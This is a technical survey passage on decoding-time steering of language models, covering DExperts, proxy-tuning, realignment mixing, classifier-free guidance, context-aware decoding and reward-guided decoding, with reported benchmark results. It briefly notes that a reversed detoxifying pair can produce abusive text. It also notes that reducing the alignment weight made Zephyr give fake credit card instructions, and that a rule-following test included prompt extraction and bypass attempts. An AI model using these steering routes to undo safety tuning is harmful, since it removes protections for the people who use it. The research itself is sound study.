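Liu and colleagues chose the guidance weight for sentiment by testing values from −3.4 to 3.4 on 1,000 neutral openings. A negative weight swaps the expert and the anti-expert, so the same pair of models can steer in either direction. Sentiment and fluency changed smoothly with the weight. The team settled on 3.2 and −3.2 because beyond those values the text lost more fluency for each gain in sentiment. At a weight of 3.2, if the expert considers a token twice as likely as the anti-expert does, that token becomes 9.2 times as likely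 relative to one that both models rate equally. The swap also lets anyone who has a detoxifying pair use it to generate abusive text, a risk the team acknowledges.

DExperts reports a preliminary test in which the sentiment experts steer a model that reproduces its input. The goal was to change a sentence's tone and keep its content. "Oatmilk is tasty and good for the environment" became "Oatmilk is toxic and bad for the environment". A review that praised a restaurant's food and complained about its staff became "A very nice restaurant", which drops both points. The experts receive only the output so far, so the guidance term does nothing to preserve the original sentence's content.

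### The log-ratio as an implicit reward

DExperts' guidance term looks like a heuristic, but it has a close connection to the exact value function. Rearranging the formula for the target distribution $\pi^*$, with $\pi$ as the base model and $\beta$ as the price of KL divergence, gives the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it doesn't affect which response scores higher. Anyone with both the tuned and untuned models can therefore use the models' log-probabilities to compute the reward, up to a constant for each prompt.

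*An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) applies this to any fine-tuned model, even one trained without a reward. If the reward is defined as $\beta \log(\pi_{\text{tuned}}/\pi)$, then $Z(x)$ equals 1 and the tuned model is exactly the optimum. This holds by construction, so it doesn't show that the reward is a good one. If fine-tuning happened to make answers longer, this implicit reward favours length. In DExperts, the expert is GPT-2 fine-tuned on wanted text and the anti-expert is GPT-2 fine-tuned on unwanted text, so the guidance term is the expert's implicit reward minus the anti-expert's.

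For a single token, the log-ratio measures how much the token changes the value of the text. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Aware Decoding*, set out the derivation. When the reward comes only at the end of the response, it reduces to

$$\log \frac{\pi^*(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi(v \mid x, y_{<t})} = \frac{V(x, y_{<t}, v) - V(x, y_{<t})}{\beta}$$

The second value is the same for every candidate, so the log-ratio ranks tokens exactly as the value function does. In the earlier two-token example, the target starts with A 16% of the time instead of 60%, a ratio of 0.26, and with B 84% of the time instead of 40%, a ratio of 2.1. B's ratio is eight times A's, and so is its chance of a good ending (0.8 versus 0.1). A perfectly tuned model therefore supplies the forecast that FUDGE has to learn with a separate classifier, though real tuned models supply only an approximation.

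Adding this log-ratio with a weight of 1 to the model it came from just reproduces the tuned model. The log-ratio is useful when a developer applies it to a different base model or changes its weight.

### Applying a small model's tuning to a large one

Tuning a large model is expensive, and for a closed model it may be impossible. Mitchell and colleagues and Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, therefore tune a small model and transfer the change. They use the same formula, which the first team calls emulated fine-tuning and the second proxy-tuning:

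$$z_{\text{large}} + \big(z_{\text{small, tuned}} - z_{\text{small, untuned}}\big)$$

Mitchell and colleagues illustrate it with a question about where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. Suppose the small models have no idea which city is right, and the untuned models often continue with his year of birth instead:

| Next token | Small, untuned | Small, tuned | Ratio | Large, untuned | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
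| 1955 | 50% | 2% | 0.04 | 60% | 3.0% |
| Paris | 25% | 49% | 1.96 | 36% | 87.3% |
| Beijing | 25% | 49% | 1.96 | 4% | 9.7% |

The difference between the two small models' scores steers the large model toward naming a place, while the large model's own scores favor the right city. Both small models make the same errors about the city, so subtracting one model's scores from the other's cancels those errors.

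Mitchell and colleagues used this method to study what each stage of training contributes. They tested three model families from 2023, including Llama 2, on 512 questions and had GPT-4 judge the answers. Combining a large untuned model with small-scale tuning captured nearly 70% of the gain in factual accuracy from the small tuned model to the large one. Combining a small untuned model with large-scale tuning mainly improved helpfulness. GPT-4 and crowdworkers agreed on whether an answer contained an error only 61% of the time, but GPT-4 was right in 77% of the disagreements that the researchers checked themselves.

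Liu, Han and colleagues steered the untuned 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 with the 7-billion-parameter version and its chat-tuned counterpart. Averaged over five measures, proxy-tuning closed 88% of the gap between the untuned 70B model and Meta's own 70B chat model. That average flatters the method, because an untuned model barely answers questions at all. A user of proxy-tuning already has the small chat model, so the relevant gain is the improvement over that model:

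| Measure | 7B chat | 70B untuned | 70B proxy-tuned | 70B chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wins on open-ended instructions | 82.5% | 3.7% | 88.0% | 90.4% |
| Grade-school maths (GSM8K) | 23.0% | 9.6% | 32.0% | 51.8% |
| True and informative answers (TruthfulQA) | 81.3% | 53.9% | 85.1% | 79.6% |

On maths, proxy-tuning closed less than a third of the gap between the small chat model and the large one. On TruthfulQA, a set of misleading questions, it beat the large chat model. Liu, Han and colleagues suggest that steering may preserve knowledge that direct tuning damages. Their other measurements are consistent with this. Proxy-tuning mostly raised the probability of stylistic phrases and reasoning steps, and had less effect on the results of calculations. It changed the most probable token at only 14% to 25% of positions, mostly early in the answer. But steering only the first few tokens was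 not enough, because the untuned model then tended to repeat itself endlessly.

The guidance weight involves a trade-off here too. Raising it from 0.2 to 2.0 made answers on TruthfulQA steadily more truthful, but they were most informative at 0.4, probably because stronger guidance also made the model decline more questions.

Proxy-tuning runs three models instead of one, which makes it slower. It took about 1.5 times as long as the tuned 70B model on the same hardware, and about 2.4 times as long at 13B, where the small models account for more of the computation. Mitchell and colleagues reduced the extra time with speculative decoding, in which the small tuned model drafts several tokens and the other two models check them all at once. On one set of questions, this raised the speed from 6.1 to 15.1 tokens per second, compared with 9.3 for a tuned 70B model on its own.

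### When the models don't match

The small model's ignorance cancels out only if tuning leaves it unchanged. If tuning had also shifted the small model toward Beijing, so that it gave Beijing 70% and Paris 28%, the combined probability of Beijing would rise from 9.7% to 20.8%, even though the large model had the right answer. Tuning a small model on facts it hasn't learned can easily cause such shifts.

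The small pair also can't transfer a skill that small-scale tuning doesn't produce, which may explain the weak maths results. Tuning specifically on maths problems gave better results. The small model reached 40.6%, the proxy-tuned 70B model 53.9% and a directly tuned 70B model 67.9%.

The mismatch is reversed for computer code, where the small expert has the specialist knowledge and the large model adds little. A 7B model trained on code solved 68.9% of a set of Python problems within ten attempts. Using it to steer the general 13B model gave 65.7%, and using it to steer the general 70B model gave 70.7%. A 70B model trained on code reached 89.2%. On a second set of coding problems, both combinations did worse than the small specialist alone. The formula is equivalent to adding the difference between the large and small general models to the small specialist, and here that difference apparently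 contained little that was useful for programming.

Very improbable tokens cause trouble here, as they do in DExperts. Mitchell and colleagues warn that for these tokens, the ratio of the large model's probability to the small untuned model's can become enormous. They tried switching off the correction for tokens outside the small tuned model's nucleus. The mildest filter reduced factual errors from 0.300 to 0.289 per answer, but the two stricter ones raised them to about 0.35, so the benefit is doubtful. Truncating the large model's tokens first would sometimes remove tokens that tuning needs to introduce, because the base model gives them almost no probability. For example, the maths training data marked each final answer with four hash symbols, and the proxy-tuned models reproduced this format in more than 99.7% of their answers.

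The formula also requires all the models to use the same vocabulary. If the large model writes "awful" as one token and the small ones split it into "aw" and "ful", the small models have no single logit to add to the large model's. Their probability for "aw" can't substitute, because it also covers "awkward" and "awesome". Liu, Han and colleagues note that companies often publish a closed model's tokeniser, so a developer could build small models to match. They also note that techniques exist for combining different vocabularies.

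They avoided the problem with GPT-3.5 by using multiple-choice questions about recent news, where only the tokens A, B, C and D mattered. OpenAI's API returned only five log-probabilities and could not continue a partial answer, so the team could steer only one token. Accuracy rose only from 54.2% to 56.5%, even though the expert had trained on articles retrieved for the test questions themselves.

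### Adjusting how strongly a model is aligned

The weight of the log-ratio is useful even when a developer has tuned the large model itself. RLHF and DPO fix the price $\beta$ of departing from the base model during training, and finding a good value normally means training several models. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, instead train one and mix its logits with those of the model before preference training:

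$$\lambda\, z_{\text{aligned}} + (1-\lambda)\, z_{\text{unaligned}}$$

This is the unaligned model plus $\lambda$ times the log-ratio. The paper proves that, for whole responses, a weight of $\lambda$ gives the optimum for a KL penalty coefficient of $\beta/\lambda$. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives the unaligned model, $\lambda = 1$ gives the aligned one, and values above 1 extrapolate beyond anything the developer trained.

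The rule is only approximate when applied token by token, as is guidance with any weight other than 1. In the two-token example with $\beta = 0.5$, the target starts with A 29% of the time. Halving $\beta$ to 0.25 should reduce this to 18%, but doubling $\lambda$ at each token reduces it to 10%. Liu, Guo and colleagues nevertheless report that mixed and retrained models behave very similarly in practice.

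The effect is visible when Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, is asked how to make a fake credit card. At $\lambda = 0$, it gives instructions. At 1/6, it condemns the crime but still offers a general overview, and at 1, it advises against the idea. At 10, it still refuses, but words run together and the sentences start to become incoherent.

Mixing doubles the time and memory needed for each token, so the paper recommends using it to find a promising $\beta$ and then retraining only at that value. Averaging the two models' weights takes less time and memory but performs worse. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) removes this overhead during decoding by training a single model to imitate the mixture.

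### Choosing tokens by the log-ratio alone

As $\lambda$ grows, the log-ratio outweighs the base model's log-probabilities. Alignment-aware decoding selects tokens by the ratio alone, which is the limit of large $\lambda$. Berdoz and colleagues argue that even a perfectly aligned model inherits biases from the model it was tuned from. If that earlier model gives a mediocre response a much higher probability than a better one, the aligned model may still rank the mediocre response higher. Dividing by the earlier model's probability removes this advantage.

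Without a filter, the method would produce nonsense. Suppose "the" has a probability of 62% before DPO and 60% after, while some odd word rises from 0.001% to 0.01%. The odd word has a much higher ratio of new to old probability. The method therefore considers only tokens with at least a tenth of the top token's probability in the aligned model, which is 6% here, and picks the one with the highest ratio. If "a" had risen from 3% to 7%, the method would choose "a". It always takes the highest-ranked token rather than sampling from the target distribution, and it does not penalize KL divergence.

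Berdoz and colleagues tested the method on Llama and Qwen models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. In 502 comparisons by 40 people, raters preferred its responses to those from greedy decoding of the same DPO model 58.7% of the time, and to those from a version of emulated fine-tuning 70.8% of the time. On the openly published OLMo 2 models, an AI judge preferred the method to greedy decoding in 71.5% of cases at 7 billion parameters and 75.2% at 13 billion. The judge preferred it to emulated fine-tuning less often, in 58.1% and 55.8% of cases.

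Part of the advantage in the main experiments comes from light training. The DPO models were trained on only a tenth of the preference data, and training updated only a small set of added weights, so their ordinary output did not yet reflect much of the preference signal. When the team tuned all the weights of two Llama models, the gains shrank, and emulated fine-tuning earned a higher reward in three of twelve tests. Results were mixed for models trained with PPO, a standard RLHF algorithm.

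The ratio also works best between a model and its own predecessor. When the team replaced the 8-billion-parameter predecessor with smaller Llama chat models, the average reward on one dataset fell from 19.3 to 13.1 and 10.9, below the 13.6 of plain greedy decoding. The smaller models had also been tuned for chat, so dividing by their probabilities probably cancelled some of the wanted behaviour along with the unwanted bias. If developers release only the final chat model's weights, others therefore cannot use the log-ratio this way.

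## Contrasting a model with itself: classifier-free guidance for text

DExperts needs two fine-tuned models besides the base model. Classifier-free guidance (CFG) makes a similar comparison using only the base model, which it runs once with the prompt and once without. Jonathan Ho and Tim Salimans proposed the technique for image generators in 2022. *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* (Sanchez, Fan and colleagues, 2023) applied it to language models.

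### A classifier that needs no training

Write $c$ for the prompt or instruction, $y_{<t}$ for the response so far and $v$ for a candidate token. The program gives each candidate the score

$$\log p(v \mid y_{<t}) + \gamma\,\big[\log p(v \mid c, y_{<t}) - \log p(v \mid y_{<t})\big]$$

and applies softmax to the scores. With the guidance weight $\gamma$ at 0, the output ignores the prompt. At 1, the unprompted terms cancel and the result is ordinary prompting. Above 1, the method exaggerates whatever difference the prompt makes.

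The name comes from Bayes' theorem, which turns the difference in brackets into the output of a classifier:

$$\frac{p(v \mid c, y_{<t})}{p(v \mid y_{<t})} = \frac{p(c \mid y_{<t}, v)}{p(c \mid y_{<t})}$$

The numerator on the right is the probability that a text with this beginning follows prompt $c$ rather than some other prompt. The denominator is the same for every candidate, so the difference in log-probabilities ranks tokens exactly as a classifier for "this text follows $c$" would, without anyone having to train one. Image generators need training in which the prompt is sometimes missing, but language models can already continue a passage without seeing its beginning because they learn from limited windows of text.

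A weight of 1 is the exact rule for the attribute "follows $c$", and ordinary prompting already achieves it, so every weight above 1 overshoots. *Progress by Pieces* (2025) notes that guided sampling does not in general produce the reweighted distribution over whole outputs that early accounts described. This is the usual result of rescaling after every token. Text can also follow a prompt, in the sense of coming after it, without obeying it. A reply that repeats the prompt's vocabulary is easy to recognise as a reply to that prompt, even if it doesn't do what the prompt asked.

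### How a rare token can win

Suppose the instruction is to reply enthusiastically and the response so far is "The soup was":

| Next token | No instruction | With instruction (γ = 1) | Ratio | γ = 1.5 | γ = 3 | γ = 3, with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| delicious | 20% | 60% | 3 | 78.1% | 34.8% | 98.2% |
| good | 79.999% | 39.9% | 0.5 | 21.2% | 0.6% | 1.8% |
| WOW | 0.001% | 0.1% | 100 | 0.8% | 64.5% | 0 |

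Guidance multiplies each token's prompted probability by the ratio raised to the power $\gamma - 1$. At $\gamma = 1.5$, the ratio of 100 for "WOW" becomes a factor of 10, too small to matter. At $\gamma = 3$, it becomes a factor of 10,000, and a token that the prompted model would pick once in a thousand times becomes the most likely choice.

Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested guidance on chatbots' system prompts and added a plausibility threshold to prevent this. Like the filter in alignment-aware decoding, it removes improbable tokens, keeping only those with at least a tenth of the top token's prompted probability. Here the cutoff is 6%, so "WOW" is removed and "delicious" ranks first. The threshold brought only modest gains in their tests.

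The threshold can also distort experiments. If the prompted model is confident, only one token passes the threshold, and sampling becomes greedy decoding. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) argues that this accounts for much of the reported success of contrastive methods in models that read images. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) reports how often captions from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL mentioned objects missing from the picture: 31.2% with plain sampling, 28.8% with a contrastive method that used a threshold, and 22.8% with greedy decoding and no contrast. A fair test of guidance on tasks with one right answer therefore needs a greedy baseline.

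### Choosing what to leave out

The second run doesn't have to omit the whole prompt. It can use a different prompt $\bar c$, called a negative prompt, in place of the empty one:

$$\log p(v \mid \bar c, y_{<t}) + \gamma\,\big[\log p(v \mid c, y_{<t}) - \log p(v \mid \bar c, y_{<t})\big]$$

Users of image generators put unwanted qualities, such as "low resolution", in the negative prompt. For chatbots, Sanchez and colleagues used the default system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation, as the negative prompt. It ended by asking for "an appropriate response", while the wanted version asked for "a sad response". What the two prompts share largely cancels, so guidance amplifies the sadness and leaves the rest of the instruction alone. *Beyond Tokens* lists a similar safety method called ROSE, which uses pairs of prompts with opposite meanings.

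Guidance strengthens whatever the second prompt omits. If that prompt omits everything, guidance strengthens the topic, format and tone along with the instruction the user cares about. Mu and colleagues tested this choice on a benchmark of rule-following games, including one where the answer is "submarine" and a rule forbids the model to repeat it. The second prompt omitted either the whole system prompt or only the rules, keeping the description of the game. Omitting only the rules appears to have worked better, scoring 63.3% at a weight of 2, compared with 60.7% for omitting the whole system prompt and 62.3% for no guidance.

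Each generated token takes two passes through the base model, so generation needs about twice the computation. Only one set of weights has to be stored, whereas DExperts also has to load its experts. Sanchez and colleagues tested whether an unguided model of twice the size would perform better for the same computation. They found no significant difference on five of nine tasks, and each approach did better on two of the other four. This does not show that the two are equal, but the guided model needs roughly half the memory.

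### Context-aware decoding

*Trusting Your Evidence* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2023) applies the same contrast to a document the model is supposed to rely on. The second run keeps the question but leaves out the document. The paper's weight $\alpha$ equals $\gamma - 1$, so $\alpha = 0$ is ordinary decoding.

In their example, the prompt includes a document listing Argentina's World Cup wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022. Asked how many times Argentina has won, LLaMA, a 2023 model with older training data, still answers "Two". Suppose the document lowers the probability of "Two" from 70% to 50% and raises that of "Three" from 20% to 45%. Greedy decoding still picks "Two". With $\alpha = 1$, the probability of "Three" rises to 73%.

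The largest gains came on questions where the researchers had replaced the true answer in the document with a random one. With greedy decoding, the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA gave the document's answer in 9.6% of cases without guidance and 37.7% with it. On another test, which asked for a proverb with an unusual last word, guidance raised accuracy from 25.8% to 50.6%. Both sides of these comparisons used greedy decoding, so a sharper distribution cannot explain the gains. It could explain part of the improvement in news summaries, where the baseline was nucleus sampling.

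A model scores higher on the replaced-answer test when it answers from a false document. Using the document is right when it is more reliable than the model's memory, but the method cannot check whether the document or the memory is correct.

*Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) describes the method as requiring twice the computation of ordinary decoding. That figure applies to each generated token, but the program reads the document only once. By the formula in *Context-aware Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Query-focused Summarization* (2023), a 1,000-token document with a 20-token question and a 100-token answer requires only 11% more computation in total.

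### Results on 2023 models

Sanchez and colleagues tested 15 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and LLaMA families on nine standard benchmarks, all with a guidance weight of 1.5. The unprompted run kept only the last token of the prompt. For the smallest and largest LLaMA models, accuracy changed as follows:

| Task | 7B, unguided | 7B, guided | 65B, unguided | 65B, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 73.6% | 81.3% | 79.1% | 84.0% |
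| Most sensible ending (HellaSwag) | 73.0% | 76.9% | 84.1% | 86.3% |
| Harder science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 41.5% | 43.9% | 55.6% | 59.0% |
| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 73.1% | 71.8% | 84.8% | 83.0% |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 56.0% | 52.7% | 73.3% | 71.8% |
| Resolving ambiguous references (WinoGrande) | 67.1% | 65.5% | 77.4% | 76.1% |

The gain on LAMBADA makes sense, because the missing word depends on the whole passage and the contrast favours words that the passage makes likely. It raised the 7B model's score above the 77.9% of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. WinoGrande scores fell for all 15 models, and BoolQ and TriviaQA scores fell at every size of LLaMA. The paper does not explain the WinoGrande losses. On trivia, the contrast penalises words that are likely without the prompt, which may sometimes include the correct answer.

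When the model worked through mathematics problems step by step, a small amount of guidance raised accuracy and put more answers in a readable format. At high guidance weights, the format stayed correct but the reasoning got worse.

For computer code, the best weight depended on the model. The smallest CodeGen model solved 11.0% of 164 Python problems on the first attempt without guidance, 11.8% at a weight of 1.1 and 8.6% at 2. The gain at 1.1 is about one problem. With 100 attempts per problem, every weight above 1 lowered the share solved, from 22.0% to 20.1% at 1.1 and 17.6% at 2. Guidance made the programs less varied, and the rare correct attempts on hard problems disappeared. For the two larger CodeGen models, the best weight was 1.5, which raised first-attempt success from 19.5% to 20.9%. The paper gives identical figures for both models, which is probably a copying error.

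The human preference test used GPT4All, a small chatbot from 2023, with 25 system prompts and 46 user questions. Volunteers saw a guided and an unguided reply without knowing which was which, and chose the one that better followed the system prompt and the one that better answered the user. At a weight of 3, they preferred the guided reply 75% of the time for following the system prompt and 52% of the time for answering the user. At weights of 4 and above, answers to the user got worse. The 611 votes covered six weights, and about 100 votes per weight is enough to show a clear preference at 3 but not to locate the best weight precisely.

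### System prompts: guidance against fine-tuning

Mu and colleagues ran a larger test of the same use. They wrote 239 test messages for 14 system prompts based on real ones from OpenAI's GPT Store and the HuggingChat website. Many of the messages asked the model to break a rule. In another 504 conversations, they tried to distract the model with examples of unrelated tasks. They used GPT-4o to grade the replies, and its grades matched their own labels in 94% of a sample. They also ran three other benchmarks, which covered the rule-following games (S-RuLES), attempts to extract or bypass a secret code (TensorTrust) and precise formatting instructions (S-IFEval).

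The model was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which Meta had already tuned to follow instructions. For comparison, the team fine-tuned it further on about 151,000 example conversations and then applied DPO with about 30,000 preference pairs. The table gives the share of tests passed, with the baselines from the same runs as the guided results:

| Test | Instruct model | Guided, γ = 1.5 | Guided, best γ | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned and guided, best γ |
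|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten messages | 51.9% | 54.4% | 57.7% | 66.5% | 68.2% |
| Distractors | 63.3% | 78.2% | 78.8% | 81.3% | 83.9% |
| S-RuLES | 62.3% | 63.5% | 64.0% | 85.3% | 86.6% |
| TensorTrust | 55.4% | 59.8% | 61.0% | 77.8% | 79.7% |
| S-IFEval | 66.6% | 75.5% | 77.2% | 84.0% | 85.1% |

Guidance clearly helped against distraction and with formatting. The other gains are small enough to be noise, especially because the team picked the best weight for each benchmark from the same test results. Fine-tuning with DPO did better than guidance on every benchmark, and by about 17 to 21 points on the two with the most hostile messages. Adding guidance to the fine-tuned model raised scores by only one to three points, all within the margin of error.

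The paper's summary table makes guidance look stronger because it lists lower scores for the unguided model. On S-RuLES, it lists the unguided model at 54.9%, which raises the apparent gain from 1.7 points to 9.

Supervised fine-tuning without DPO was a less reliable alternative. It raised the TensorTrust score to 77.1% but cut the distractor score to 29.2%, far below the guided model's. A developer who lacks preference data and mainly worries about a chatbot drifting off task might therefore do better with guidance, though the case for training is much stronger if the developer expects attacks.

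### Masked diffusion language models

Masked diffusion language models start with a response made entirely of mask symbols and fill in positions over many steps, in an order that depends on the model's confidence rather than from left to right. Guidance uses the same formula at each step, but researchers have to construct the unconditional input, usually by leaving the prompt empty or masking every token in it. *Simple Denoising Diffusion Language Models* (2025) uses random tokens instead.

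*Adaptive Classifier-Free Guidance via Dynamic Low-Confidence Masking* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2025) rebuilds the input for the second run at every step. It finds the visible tokens in which the model has the least confidence and masks them, up to 70% of all visible tokens. This concentrates the contrast on the low-confidence parts of the text. On LLaDA 8B, a masked diffusion model from 2025, standard guidance raised the score on grade-school mathematics only from 70.7% to 70.8%, while the adaptive version raised it to 73.5%. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the score rose from 26.1% to 29.4% with standard guidance and to 33.3% with the adaptive version.

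Zhou, Wang and Van de Cruys (2026), in *Commitment Before Realization*, examined which prompts benefit from guidance. They tested the instruction-tuned LLaDA on 13 kinds of task, such as using given keywords or keeping to a length, with 200 prompts each and a guidance weight equivalent to $\gamma = 3$. Every kind included some prompts that succeeded without guidance, some that needed it, some that it harmed and some that failed either way.

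Where guidance helped, most of its effect came early. The team looked for the first point after which the program could switch guidance off, keep the prompt and lose at most three percentage points of success. On the 12 kinds of task where such a point existed for some prompts, the median lay between 16% and 42% of the way through, often with most of the text still masked. On sentiment, switching guidance off early raised success from 66.6% to 70.8%. But across the 12 kinds of task, between 4% and 49% of the prompts had no safe early point, and finding it requires completing the same text many times.

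The paper also derives when guidance helps at a single step. Let $\delta$ be the guidance term for a possible next step, and $q$ the probability that the finished text will meet the requirement if the model continues with the prompt but without guidance. For a small extra weight $w = \gamma - 1$, the expected success rate changes at the rate

$$\left.\frac{d}{dw}\,\mathbb{E}[q]\,\right|_{w=0} = \mathrm{Cov}(\delta, q)$$

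The derivation uses only the reweighting and rescaling of the next step, so it also applies to models that write left to right. Guidance helps if the steps that the prompt makes more likely also lead to success. But an instruction like "don't mention the price" might make the word "price" more likely because it names the topic. The covariance can then be negative, in which case guidance makes the failure more common.

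### What instruction-tuned models still gain

Guidance can only strengthen a preference that the prompt can express and that the model already responds to. If the instruction leaves every next-token probability unchanged, the guidance term is zero and changing the guidance weight has no effect. Shi and colleagues note this for documents that don't change the model's predictions. An untuned model may respond weakly to its prompt, which leaves guidance more room to strengthen the response, while good instruction tuning trains the response into the model's parameters.

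Sanchez and colleagues compared guidance with instruction tuning on Falcon 7B. Both narrowed the distribution by similar amounts, but they mostly favoured different tokens. This suggested that the two could be combined, and guidance did improve two tuned models, GPT4All and Llama 3.1 Instruct. But the gain almost vanished after Mu and colleagues tuned Llama specifically for system prompts.

Context-aware decoding shows the same decline. Shi and colleagues tested two sizes of FLAN-T5, an instruction-tuned model. The 11-billion-parameter version already gave the document's altered answer 73.0% of the time, and guidance raised this to 77.1%. With unaltered documents, its accuracy fell from 85.5% to 82.5%. *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (2026) finds that instruction-tuned models already read a correct document faithfully, which leaves little for decoding to improve. The paper's own method,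 which can also shift the output toward the model's memory, helped mainly when the document was wrong. On ordinary questions with an instruction-tuned Mistral model, greedy decoding scored slightly higher overall than this method.

Increasing the context's influence can also do harm. *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) reports that documents that only repeated known facts or distracted from the question lowered accuracy on average across several recent models. The paper tested guided decoding on Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Ministral 3 (8 billion parameters, from late 2025), but could not test it on GPT-5 mini or GPT-5.2 because OpenAI does not expose their logits.

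According to *Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization* (2026), few developers use classifier-free guidance when running large language models. The paper instead uses the contrast during reinforcement learning to help decide which tokens to credit for a good response, so running the trained model doesn't require a second pass.

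## Reward models as the guidance signal

Unlike classifier-free guidance, a reward model can add a preference that the base model does not already have. Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, combine the two models in the simplest way. At each step, the program takes the base model's $k$ most probable next tokens, appends each one to the prefix, runs the reward model on the result and computes

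$$\log \pi(v \mid x, y_{<t}) + w\, r(x, y_{<t}, v)$$

where $w$ is the guidance weight. The greedy version takes the token with the highest total, and the stochastic version applies softmax and draws a token at random. The formula matches the exact rule with $w = 1/\beta$, except that the reward model's score for an unfinished response replaces the exact value function.

Khanov and colleagues tested ARGS on LLaMA 7B, a 2023 model, after fine-tuning it on the preferred responses in HH-RLHF, a collection of human comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness. Their reward model agreed with people on 74.6% of held-out pairs. With $w = 1.5$ and $k = 10$, the average reward was 6.87, which was 19.6% higher than with greedy decoding. The percentage means little because the zero point of a reward scale is arbitrary. Adding 100 to every reward would leave the responses unchanged but shrink the gain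 to about 1%. Some increase was also expected because the same reward model guided and scored the text.

In a more independent evaluation on 300 prompts, GPT-4 rated ARGS better than or tied with greedy decoding in 64.3% of cases, but only 54.3% against top-k sampling and 55.3% against nucleus sampling. Some of the gain over greedy decoding probably comes from avoiding repetition. For a prompt about Christmas lights, the greedy output asked three times how many strings of lights the user wanted to connect, while the ARGS output suggested equipment and a test run.

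The average reward rose with $w$ up to a point and then fell. Khanov and colleagues suspect that a large weight favours short-term reward over the quality of the whole response. Each reward model has its own scale, so $w$ has no standard setting. Khanov and colleagues used 2 for another family of models. When Lin and Zhang ran ARGS as a baseline, they used 0.5 or 1, depending on the test. The number of candidates mattered less, and results were similar with 10 and 40. With 10 candidates, generation took 1.9 times as long as greedy decoding on the 2.7-billion-parameter OPT model.

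### Scores for unfinished responses

ARGS applies the reward model to fragments, but developers train reward models on complete responses. The usual training loss, called the Bradley–Terry loss, is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-)\big)$$

where $y^+$ is the response that people preferred, $y^-$ is the other one and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. If the preferred response scores 2 points higher, the model gives that preference a probability of 88%. No fragment appears in the loss.

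Suppose a user asks how to fix a flat bicycle tyre, and the base model starts its answer with "Sorry" or "First". As a complete reply, "Sorry" is at least polite, while "First" is obviously cut off. A reward model might therefore score the fragments 1 and −1, although answers that begin with "First" turn out much better. With $w = 1$:

| Next token | Base | Score of the fragment | Guided by that score | Average score when finished | Guided by that average |
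|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorry | 40% | 1.0 | 83% | 0.5 | 5% |
| First | 60% | −1.0 | 17% | 3.0 | 95% |

Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, prove that the Bradley–Terry loss on complete responses does not constrain the scores of partial responses. In their extreme case, the reward model scores every partial response at zero and assigns the whole reward at the last token. This model fits the comparisons as well as any other with the same final scores, but ARGS using it would leave every token except the last at its base probability.

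The theorem shows that fragment scores come with no guarantee, but a real network may still generalise sensibly from complete responses to fragments. In Rashid and colleagues' own tests on summaries of Reddit posts, ARGS averaged a reward of 1.57, compared with −0.11 for top-k sampling, so its fragment scores must have contained useful information.

Other tests were less favourable to ARGS. In *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space*, Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues (2025) ran it with two ready-made reward models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. ARGS scored below best-of-1,024 in all twelve combinations of dataset, base model and reward model. In one case, ARGS averaged −11.97 and best-of-1,024 averaged −1.78. Kanai and colleagues attribute ARGS's low scores to applying a whole-response reward model to single tokens. But best-of-1,024 used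 far more computation, and their main comparison doesn't include an unsteered model, so it doesn't show whether ARGS improved on unsteered decoding.

### Training the reward model on prefixes

Rashid and colleagues' repair, PARGS, keeps the Bradley–Terry loss but applies it to prefixes of every length $i$:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y^+_{\le i}) - r(x, y^-_{\le i})\big)$$

Each prefix gets the label of its complete response, as in FUDGE. At each step, PARGS scores the ten most probable tokens with the new reward model, adds the weighted scores to the tokens' log-probabilities, and samples the next token.

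Chittepu and colleagues object to giving each prefix the label of its full response, because a rejected answer may begin well and go wrong in its last sentence. Rashid and colleagues prove, however, that with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network, these misleading labels average out, and the difference between two prefixes' scores gives the log-odds that the first will lead to the preferred response. A more lasting problem is that this prediction is based on how the responses in the preference data continue, and the base model may continue differently.

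PARGS also has no single target distribution over complete responses. Its next-token probabilities are proportional to a ratio of two RLHF solutions, one for prefixes of length $i$ and one for prefixes of length $i-1$. Rashid and colleagues accept this to avoid summing over every possible continuation.

They tested PARGS on the Reddit summaries with a fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, and on general requests from the UltraFeedback dataset with Zephyr 7B. A separate reward model scored 100 responses per method, and GPT-4 compared PARGS with the alternatives:

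| Method | Average reward, summaries | Average reward, UltraFeedback | PARGS wins / losses, summaries | PARGS wins / losses, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k sampling | −0.11 | −0.18 | – | 52% / 33% |
| Controlled Decoding | 0.32 | −0.04 | 75% / 25% | 53% / 34% |
| ARGS | 1.57 | 0.01 | 73% / 27% | 42% / 35% |
| PARGS | 2.36 | 0.21 | – | – |
| Best of 10 | 2.20 | 1.15 | 55% / 45% | 29% / 52% |

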